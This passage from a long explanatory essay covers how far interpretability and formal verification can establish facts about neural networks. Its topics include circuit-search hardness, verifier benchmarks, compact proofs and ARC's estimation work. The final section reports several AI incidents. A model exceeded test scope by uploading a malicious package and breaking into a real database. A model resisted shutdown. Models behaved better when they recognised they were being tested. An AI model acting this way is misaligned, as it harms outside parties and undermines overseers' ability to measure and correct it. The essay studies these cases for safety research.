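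Explanations can also be short because they rely on what the reader already knows. "This neuron detects dogs' heads" is brief because people know what a dog's head looks like. Such a short explanation doesn't imply that a detector could be equally small, or that the model is needlessly large. But the label leaves out how the neuron detects dogs' heads. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations detailed enough to run as a program, and a program that recognises dogs' heads would need many numbers of its own.

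Another reply is that an explanation can be useful even if nobody can hold all of it in mind, just as a telephone directory is useful because each entry is clear and easy to look up. A 20-word description of each of GPT-3's 4.7 million MLP neurons would total 94 million words. Reading them all would take about three years of full-time work, but looking up one neuron would take seconds.

A directory is most useful for questions that a few entries can answer, such as what a particular neuron contributed to a strange reply. It is much less useful for finding out whether a model would ever do a certain thing, because the answer could depend on any of the entries and on combinations of neurons that the directory doesn't list.

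### Finding the smallest circuit

Even if a short explanation exists, somebody has to find it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied how hard this can be. They considered networks made only of MLP layers and defined a circuit as any subset of the neurons, with the connections between them. They then stated two problems:

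- Local: given a network, one input and a number u, is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that input?
- Global: given a network and a number u, is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on every possible input?

Trying every circuit is infeasible, since a network with only 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets of neurons. Adolfi and colleagues proved that both problems are NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, would also give quick solutions to thousands of other problems for which decades of research have produced no fast algorithm. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it.

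One of the proofs turns the puzzle of finding four party guests who all know one another into a network. The network has an input neuron, a neuron for each guest, a neuron for each pair of guests who know each other, and an output neuron. A pair's neuron becomes active only if the neurons for both guests are present, and the output neuron becomes active only if six pair neurons are active. A circuit of 12 neurons has room for the input, the output, six pairs and four guests. Four guests form six such pairs only if they all know one another, so a working 12-neuron circuit exists exactly when the party has such a group. The same construction works for groups of any size, and finding such groups is an NP-hard problem.

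Adolfi and colleagues also considered approximate answers. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or meet every percentage margin a user might choose. Using randomness or allowing a few wrong answers doesn't help either. These results don't rule out weaker guarantees, such as a circuit at most ten times the size of the smallest.

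*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) considers the related problem of finding the smallest set of input features, such as pixels, that is enough to determine a network's answer. With n features, it is NP-hard even to find a set whose size is guaranteed to be within a factor much smaller than √n of the minimum. For a million pixels, √n is 1,000. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) had already found that a comparable problem about models of biological circuits is probably even harder.

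Some questions are much easier. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, classified many of the things that researchers look for:

| What a researcher might look for | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Easy |
| A circuit that works on one input, plus one neuron it can't do without | Easy |
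| A circuit below a given size that works on one input | NP-hard |
| A circuit below a given size that works on every input | NP-hard, and probably harder than for one input |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps with every circuit that works | NP-hard |

The second task is easy because one can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form a working circuit, which needs the neuron whose deletion changed the output. But the circuit may also contain many unnecessary neurons. For instance, two neurons might cancel each other out, so that deleting either one changes the output but deleting both does not. According to Adolfi and colleagues, a widely used method of automatic circuit discovery works in much the same way, which may be why it sometimes gives interesting results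 but often finds circuits that are too large or fail on new inputs.

The local problem is also easier than the global one in that anyone can check a circuit proposed for one input by running it once. This makes it possible to translate the local problem into a logic puzzle and give it to the kind of solver that settled the Pythagorean triples problem. A global circuit has to work on every input, so even checking a proposal may be infeasible. But the local standard is much weaker, because a circuit that only has to be right on one input may be right for irrelevant reasons.

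These worst-case results, like Rice's theorem, rule out a method that always works, but explaining a particular network may still be possible. The proofs use networks that encode difficult puzzles, and training may never produce anything similar. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is also NP-hard, yet in 2006 a team finished proving that it had found the shortest route through 85,900 points. An explanation also doesn't have to use the smallest possible circuit. OpenAI's 12-part circuit for closing quotations is easy to follow, even though a smaller one may exist.

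Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often disagree with each other and find circuits that aren't faithful. That evidence is fairly weak, since poor methods would fail on easy networks as well. Their results are still a good reason not to assume that a better search program will find the smallest circuit in every network. Researchers might do better to look for the structure that makes some networks easy, or to train networks that have it. Another option is to accept larger circuits in return for certainty. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes automated searches with provable guarantees, where the user has to trade running time against circuit size.

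### Several accounts of one network

A search may also turn up too many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only A is 1 or only B is. The intermediate steps are different, but the outputs are the same:

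| A, B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Looking inside the network did not settle which method it uses. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for Méloux and colleagues to test every circuit. They found 85 that computed the function perfectly when they deleted the rest of the network. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret all its neurons as logical operations.

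A single neuron can have several interpretations because its activation can take more than two values. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes "at least one input is 1" if activations of 1 or more count as true, and "both inputs are 1" if only 2 does. The interpretations of different neurons have to be compatible with each other, but many combinations are.

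Méloux and colleagues also started from the two methods in the table and searched the network for activations that could correspond to the intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing a step in the method and the corresponding activations in the network, then comparing the outputs. Both methods matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways in total.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

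The problem is probably smaller for language models than these numbers suggest. Many of the circuits may be minor variations on each other, and a circuit that works in isolation isn't necessarily the one the intact network relies on. A network that learns only "exclusive or" also has a lot of spare capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though there was no clear further drop after four functions. Large models learn a huge number of tasks and may have less room for alternatives, but nobody has shown that only one explanation remains. There is some reason to doubt it, because sparse autoencoders find different features from one training run to the next.

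If several explanations of a network always give the same predictions, it may not matter which one is right. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. Explanations of a network, however, may have agreed only on the inputs and interventions tested so far, and could disagree about the next one. The choice between explanations matters more for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, whose idea of explanatory faithfulness assumes that the network has an explanation of its own for researchers to match. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any part out.

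### Processes without a shortcut

Some processes may have no short explanation because nobody can predict their result faster than by running them. Stephen Wolfram calls these processes computationally irreducible and studied them in cellular automata. A simple cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells with a rule that sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Some of these rules fit on one line, but nobody has found a shortcut for predicting the patterns they produce.

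In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram trained very simple systems and concluded that learning doesn't depend on carefully designed structure. On his view, training samples the complexity that simple rules naturally produce and keeps whatever happens to perform the task. If so, a neural network could work well without containing any mechanism that a person would recognise.

Even an irreducible process can be predictable in outline. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2003), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped the cells of cellular automata into blocks, treated each block as a single cell, and looked for a new rule that would predict the blocks. Running the old rule for several steps and then summarising the result had to give the same answer as summarising first and running the new rule. They found such rules for automata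 in every class of Wolfram's classification, including at least one automaton that can carry out any computation. The new rules predict the large-scale pattern but lose the small details.

A good summary can be much shorter than the computation it describes. The five-state busy beaver, a Turing machine, runs for more than 47 million steps, but fourteen changes to one number are enough to describe them. Large parts of a language model might also have short summaries. Deleting more than nine tenths of the neuron activations in one model's chosen experts made its predictions only slightly worse, so at least some of the computation seems unnecessary.

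Irreducibility also matters less for a single answer, because a large model produces a token in a fraction of a second and anyone who wants its response to a particular prompt can run it. People want explanations mainly to predict responses to prompts they haven't tried. The problem is more serious when a model works as an agent for days, because each action changes its later inputs. Even someone who understood the model perfectly might have to simulate everything it interacts with to predict the outcome.

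Hendrycks and Hiscott favour the same remedy as Israeli and Goldenfeld. They think researchers should study patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual neurons and circuits, just as meteorologists study the weather without tracking every molecule in the air. They call this top-down approach representation engineering, and report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. It is a sensible way to get useful predictions, but their own objection about unusual cases still applies, because a coarse summary also leaves those out.

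### Human categories and alien concepts

Researchers may also impose their own categories on a network and then mistake them for discoveries. Pafla and colleagues raise this worry about an attribution graph for a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. To make the graph readable, researchers at Anthropic grouped features by hand and gave the groups names such as "Texas" and "capital".

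In a 2021 study that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT. When they used a different collection of text, the pattern vanished and the neuron responded to other kinds of sentence. Methods also come with assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that a model stores its concepts as directions and uses only a few at a time.

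Interventions partly guard against mistaking a researcher's labels for concepts the model uses. If "spider" were only a label in the researcher's mind, swapping the spider direction for the ant direction would be unlikely to change the model's answer from eight legs to six. A successful swap shows that the category is close to something the model uses, but not that the two have the same boundaries. It also can't reveal concepts that nobody has named.

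Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a model uses it but people could never understand it, even with a good explanation and a lot of effort. They think interpretability can succeed only if such concepts are rare or unimportant. This leads them to the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong version holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, as long as the knowledge inside it falls within a certain class of complexity. The weak version holds that they can understand most of what is important, under the same condition. Both versions assume that people can use notes, computers and as much time as they need.

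Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and don't argue for it. They also leave the class of complexity undefined, so nobody can yet say which models the principle covers. They compare it to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and they would like a similar theory of which minds can explain which others. The comparison offers only limited support, because a person can simulate something without understanding it. Given enough time and paper, someone could do all of a language model's arithmetic by hand and learn nothing about why it gave its answer.

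The weak version also needs a way to measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the share of variance explained, but this could be badly misleading. In the tests of the Jacobian lens, the part of an activation that held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance affected the model's answers far more than the rest did, so somebody could explain nine tenths of the variance and still miss the part with the most effect. A better measure would be how well people can predict what a model does, especially on kinds of task they didn't study.

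The principle would gain support if explanations correctly predicted new failures in larger and larger models without growing in proportion to them, or if people learned concepts that a machine had discovered first. Chess provides a little evidence that people can learn such concepts. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to be missing from human games, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. After seeing AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters did better on further positions of the same kind. This is encouraging, but the grandmasters were among the best players in the world, and the researchers had chosen concepts that seemed teachable.

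Evidence against the principle would be harder to recognise, because an alien concept looks the same as one that nobody has worked out yet. High scores for descriptions of neurons aren't conclusive either, since the AI systems that write the descriptions learned their vocabulary from people. The components that still lack a good description may be more informative. Cammarata's audit of one language model left 2 to 4 per cent of neuron poles unexplained. If better tools keep reducing that share, the principle will look more plausible. If every attempt to explain some of those neurons fails, and removing them destroys the model's most advanced abilities, they would be good candidates for neurons that represent alien concepts.

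## Proving statements about trained networks

If a network uses concepts that people can't understand, every explanation of it will be incomplete, but someone might still be able to prove that it behaves well. A trained network, like the longest computer-checked proofs, is exact but far too long for a person to read, so perhaps a program could check it too.

### Whether a network is like a long proof

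Machine-checked proofs work when the rules are exact, the checker is reliable and the statement is the right one. Neural networks nearly meet the first condition because every step is arithmetic. But computers round their results, so a proof about ideal numbers could fail when an output is extremely close to a threshold. A small margin handles most such cases.

A program that checks this arithmetic can also be small. Cryptographers have found ways for a company to prove that it ran a particular model on a particular prompt, and a customer can check the proof without repeating the computation. Anthropic's 2026 work on provable inference concerns proofs of this kind. A customer could use such a proof to detect that a company had secretly substituted a cheaper model, but not to detect a false answer from the right model.

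Unlike a mathematical proof, a trained network doesn't come with a theorem to check. People hope the network will be honest and harmless, but these properties are hard to state formally. One might define an honest model as one that never asserts what it believes to be false, but turning this into a statement about numbers requires deciding which activations count as a belief. If a probe is used to identify beliefs, the theorem would be about the probe, and a model could satisfy it while deceiving people in ways the probe misses. Harmlessness is no easier to define, since the same paragraph about drug doses could help a nurse or a poisoner.

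Other properties are easy to state exactly, and researchers can prove some of them.

### Bounding the output for many inputs at once

A network verifier is a program that tries to prove something about a network's output for every input in a chosen set. The set may be infinite, so the verifier calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, which can each be anything from 0 to 1, and two neurons:

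first neuron = max(0, a + b)

second neuron = max(0, a − b)

output = first neuron − second neuron

The task is to prove that the output never falls below −0.5. The sum a + b lies between 0 and 2, so the first neuron does too. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, and the second neuron turns negative values into zero, so its value lies between 0 and 1. The output is the first neuron minus the second, so it cannot be lower than 0 − 1 = −1. This bound holds for infinitely many inputs, but it is too loose to prove that the output stays at or above −0.5.

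The bound is loose because it assumes the first neuron can be 0 while the second is 1. The first is 0 only when a and b are both 0, and the second is 1 only when a is 1. Verifiers avoid this problem by splitting the inputs into cases. If a is at least as large as b, the output is (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b. If a is smaller than b, the second neuron is 0 and the output is a + b. Neither output can be negative, so the property holds.

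Each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so checking all of them can quickly become infeasible. In practice, many neurons stay on or stay off across a small set of inputs, and verifiers split into cases only where necessary. The best verifiers also bound each neuron's value with formulas in terms of the inputs, which preserves some of the relationships between neurons that plain ranges lose.

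### What verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how thirteen verifiers did on a shared set of problems in July 2026. For each problem, a verifier had to prove that a property holds or find an input that violates it, usually within two minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Nearly a third of these problems involved sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights, so the total is less impressive than it looks. The winner's results on five groups of problems give a better idea of the range:

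| Networks | Weights | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Similar sentences get the same label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable throughout a range of situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
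| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to an image don't change its label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to an image don't change its label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16 has more weights than the smallest version of GPT-2, so the number of weights isn't the only obstacle to verifying language models. But each of its 18 problems concerns slight changes to one photograph, sometimes to a single pixel, and a proof about one photograph doesn't cover any other. Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies activations by one another, which makes the ranges of possible values widen quickly. The two transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them further to make them easier to verify. Memory is also a limit, because standard methods have to fit the weights and the coefficients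 of the bounds on one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts techniques from the training of large models to split this data across several processors.

For language, it is also hard to choose which inputs a proof should cover. A range of brightness values defines a natural set of images, but there is no comparable range of sentences. The competition's sentence classifiers take 30 numbers as input instead of text. A larger model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the designers reduce to 30. They did this for many paraphrases of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all the results. The verifier had to show that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box, but a paraphrase that nobody thought of could fall outside it. Covering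 every text up to some length would avoid this, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a method that ignores the model's structure may then have to try every one of them.

The verifiers also need checking. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. Under the competition's rules, a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers had already removed most problems that have one. The score therefore doesn't show whether ACT has a better method or a bug. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. This would matter even more for the second-place tool, vibecheck,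 because Anthropic's Claude wrote most of it in two months and checkable proofs would remove the need to trust that code.

### Compact proofs

None of these verifiers requires an explanation of how a network works. Gross and colleagues, by contrast, trained transformers to output the largest of four numbers and used their explanation of the networks to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs.

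Each proof combines a program that computes a number from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that this number can't exceed that network's true accuracy. The argument is written once and covers every network with the same design, so running the program on any of them gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. Because the argument is short, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how many operations the program performs.

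The longest proof checks all 64 × 64 × 64 × 64 = 16,777,216 inputs, which takes an estimated 140 trillion operations. A fifth position would multiply the number of inputs by 64.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that the attention head only blends its inputs. In place of the input 50, 12, 31, 7, the program tests simpler ones with the same largest and last numbers, such as 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on all these simpler inputs, it must also be right on the mixed one. The program also assumes the least favourable order for the numbers, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because order hardly affects these networks. This leaves fewer than 200,000 cases to test.

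The shortest proofs use the rest of the explanation. Larger numbers get more attention almost regardless of what the last number is, so the program can lump together all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst about them. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. These four show the pattern:

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
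|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Try only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with cheaper bounds on errors in attention | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The last column counts the quantities that a proof takes from the network without explaining them. Proofs that rest on more understanding tend to be shorter. The part dealing with the matrices that together copy the chosen number was hard to shorten, apparently because nobody had worked out how they do it. Understanding also has to be accurate to be useful. The rule that larger numbers get more attention describes the attention scores more closely in some networks than in others, and proofs of the same length generally guaranteed more for the networks where the rule fit better.

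*Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on what makes such explanations good, recommends the method for grading them. A better explanation should give a higher guarantee with less computation. The test is demanding because an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't match the weights can't be used to prove a guarantee.

But the guarantees are loose. The second proof allows for as many as 790,000 mistakes, while the networks make about 13,000 on average. As in the two-neuron example, the shorter proofs add up worst cases that can't occur together. The main cause is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the small errors that remain after an explanation has accounted for the main pattern. If 100 unrelated errors are each either +1 or −1, their sum will typically be about 10 in size, but a proof that includes no information about their signs has to allow for 100. When Gross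 and colleagues approximated each of the attention matrices separately, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became useless. That network had only one layer, and later layers can amplify errors from earlier ones, so the problem would probably be much worse in a large model.

### From toy networks towards language models

Researchers have since obtained useful compact proofs for transformers that do clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing each proof by hand as the main bottleneck. It proposes starting from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns features from several layers at once. The paper leaves the formal proof to later work, however.

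Others have applied network verifiers to explanations of language models. Claims such as "this transcoder matches this MLP to within δ" can be stated exactly, unlike "this model is honest." In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested such exact claims on GPT-2. They collected paraphrases of a sentence, took the smallest region containing the resulting activations at a given layer, and used a verifier to bound the largest error anywhere in that region.

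In an early layer, they proved that a sparse autoencoder's error stays below 1 for each number in the residual stream. Paraphrasing can change the stream by about as much, and the results for later layers were worse. Training the autoencoder with the verifier's bound in mind cut the guaranteed maximum error in one layer by about 90 per cent. Even then, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 strongest features under a paraphrase. The autoencoder is not the only cause, because replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own next-token prediction in 21 per cent of cases.

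Each of these proofs covers a single layer. Verifiers can't yet track a set of sentences through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff built a new region at each layer from observed activations, and a paraphrase they didn't try could produce activations outside it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) connects GPT-2's first two layers in proofs about what they attend to, but only for small neighbourhoods around five sample inputs. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and current models can have thousands of times as many weights.

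### Estimating behaviour without proof

If worst-case noise ruins proofs, one option is to estimate a network's behaviour without assuming the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, works on heuristic arguments, which make such estimates from the network's weights by treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

Suppose a and b in the two-neuron network are random and independent, and someone wants to estimate the average output. The first neuron averages 1. The difference a − b averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.41. If its values followed a bell curve with that spread, the second neuron would average about 0.163, so the output should average about 0.837. The exact answer is 0.833. This method doesn't require running the network, but its result isn't guaranteed. If b always equalled a, the second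 neuron would always be 0 and the true average would be 1. Someone who discovered this would revise the estimate.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set itself the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling, as described in its *Competing with sampling*. Sampling means running a network on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC conjectures that a method that works from the network's structure can estimate anything sampling can, and at least as well. *Low probability estimation* calls this the matching sampling principle.

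The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that outperformed sampling on one kind of network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and random weights. The method was more accurate over a very wide range of computing budgets, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations for the same accuracy. It did even better on rare events. A thousand samples will probably miss something that happens once in 100,000 inputs, but with a similar amount of computation the method could sometimes estimate such a probability to within 30 per cent.

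This matters for safety because a model might do something disastrous so rarely that no test catches it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would like to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that this plan requires a mathematically defined function that scores how good outputs are. Someone still has to define that function, though it may be slow and impractical.

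The bigger gap is between random networks and trained ones. ARC's method starts by assuming that activations roughly follow bell curves, and training creates structure that breaks this assumption. A language model also depends on facts about the world. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* discusses the example that "Obama" follows "Barack", which nobody could deduce from the rules of arithmetic. An estimate has to assume some facts of this kind. The hope is that a training process could learn which ones to accept, just as ordinary training learns the facts themselves.

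Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its plan as two bets. The first is that every computational regularity has an explanation good enough to predict it, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity, which he gives less than even odds. Mathematicians have explained most of the surprising patterns they discovered by hand, so perhaps gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, could also find explanations for what it produces. The analogy is suggestive but weak, because mathematicians tend to study patterns they have some hope of explaining. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

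These explanations could be as large as the network, since nobody would need to read them. But they would lack the main advantage of an unread proof, because no checker can certify that an estimate is right. People can compare the estimates with sampling where sampling works, but would have to trust them for events too rare to sample.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that safety requires proof, because tests can only sample a system's behaviour and a capable AI might behave well because it recognises a test. They propose three components: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee could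 be a limit on the probability of harm. The AI could stay a black box if a simpler system blocked any action that lacked a proof.

Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof about a model of the world is only as good as the model, and that nobody can model the most worrying dangers well enough. The difficulty already appears in one group of problems in the verification competition, which test whether a neural network can keep a small simulated drone stable. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 of them, but the drone in the proof is itself a small neural network, trained to imitate the equations of a drone that moves in two dimensions. This model leaves out gusts of wind and worn motors. Proving that an AI's advice will never help to start a pandemic would require a model of human biology and of what people might do with the advice.

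Defenders can reply that many useful systems need only narrow guarantees. For example, engineers have good equations for electricity grids, and another group of problems uses them to test networks that predict how to run a grid. The verifier checks that the networks' answers don't break physical limits, such as the maximum flow on a power line, by more than a set amount. The winning verifier settled 68 of the 69 problems. The designers of the problems note, though, that the changes in demand they consider don't exactly match physical laws. The operating-system kernel seL4 also rests on assumptions about its hardware, but is still much harder to attack than ordinary software.

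A second reply is to prove statements about what a model produces rather than about the model itself. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries, for example, hold regardless of why Claude wrote them. A proof about a program written by an AI that wanted to cause harm could also be relied on, as long as the specification ruled out that harm. This seems the most practical use of formal proof in AI safety at present, because it avoids the difficulties caused by the network's size and internal noise.

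Both replies greatly narrow the claim, from "this AI is safe" to "this controller respects these limits" or "this program meets this specification". A company could remove a large class of risks by accepting only code from its AI that has been proved to meet its specification. This wouldn't work for medical advice, business plans or an agent's emails, because nobody knows how to state formally what makes an email good.

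## What inspection can establish about safety

Nobody can state "this model has no harmful motives" exactly enough to prove it. Anyone who wants to know whether a model is safe has to rely on evidence instead, and how much they need depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This is why the model caused an incident | The behaviour changes when researchers change only the suspected cause |
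| The model has a known problem, at a certain rate | A test with measured rates of misses and false alarms, on cases like those in real use |
| The model has a problem that nobody had thought of | A search that produces a specific suspicion, and a test that confirms it |
| The model has no serious problem | A search that would have found almost any such problem |

The claims in the table get harder to support from top to bottom. An investigator explaining an incident already knows what happened and roughly where to look, while declaring a model free of serious problems is a claim about every prompt it might receive.

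### Explaining an incident

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later published a longer investigation. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional company's machines. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software. One of the machines leaked its login details, which the model used to get into a company's database.

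Throughout the incident, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first concluded that the model had attacked real systems because it believed this. The company has since withdrawn that explanation and says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what it wrote.

To test the explanation, investigators took the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them to other copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the history. These copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. It could therefore recognise the evidence but usually didn't.

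The investigators also edited what the model had read shortly before its harmful actions and reran it from those points. In reruns starting just before the model committed to uploading the package, adding signs that the target was a real system made it much more likely to write that the target might be real (88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent), but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a line stating that the target was a live host on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of reruns.

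Another experiment suggests that the model tended to continue whatever it had already started. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped the model in 90 per cent of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when three of the model's own turns came in between.

None of these experiments required looking at activations, but two methods that do added a little more evidence. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. When the model described its environment as simulated, the lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of text positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar passages. The output of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) indicated that the environment was real during 44 (19 per cent) of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called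 it simulated. However, NLA output often contains made-up details, so this figure means little unless we know how often it would mention a real environment if the model had no doubts.

The NLAs also consistently described 103 of the model's 2,430 answers to follow-up questions in terms such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these descriptions may just summarise the text, since the model was in fact writing an argument for carrying on. The company calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements didn't fully match its internal state. It puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers, which researchers have more experience interpreting.

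The investigation explains fairly well what kept the model going, but when Anthropic searched the model's training for the root cause of the tendency, it did not find a definite one. Investigators had more success with the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian, because they found the faulty training examples.

A faulty test setup can't be the whole explanation either. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs, affecting real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately enabled internet access. Both organisations had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that come with released models, so ordinary users would be less likely to see such behaviour.

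Sometimes investigators can find the cause of a model's behaviour by reading its written reasoning and changing its prompt. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave an example in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025. A model working through some maths problems had resisted being shut down, which looked like self-preservation. One of Nanda's colleagues read its reasoning and found that it seemed to be trying to finish the problems. When the team told the model that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing, the resistance disappeared. The team ended the project without using any interpretability tools.

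### Measuring a known problem

Anthropic had a different difficulty when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the rate of misalignment on the company's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

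Researchers at Anthropic used steering to suppress this awareness. They used only one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented being in a test. When they subtracted this direction during the tests, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8 per cent.

The true rate could be higher than 8 per cent, because steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be lower, because pushing activations away from their usual values might cause misbehaviour unrelated to that awareness. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. The 8 per cent is therefore a rough estimate, but the experiment gives good reason to reject the 0 per cent figure, which might otherwise have reassured people.

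This success required very little understanding of how the model works. Directions from sparse autoencoders, which had taken far more effort to develop, worked no better than the direction from a single pair of prompts. But the researchers had to suspect test awareness before they could suppress it, and the method would not have revealed a problem they hadn't considered.

A model that knows it is being tested may behave worse than it does in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often think about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI suggests that the difference depends partly on what a model thinks the test is measuring. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing models, even though they understated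 how often the models respected warnings.

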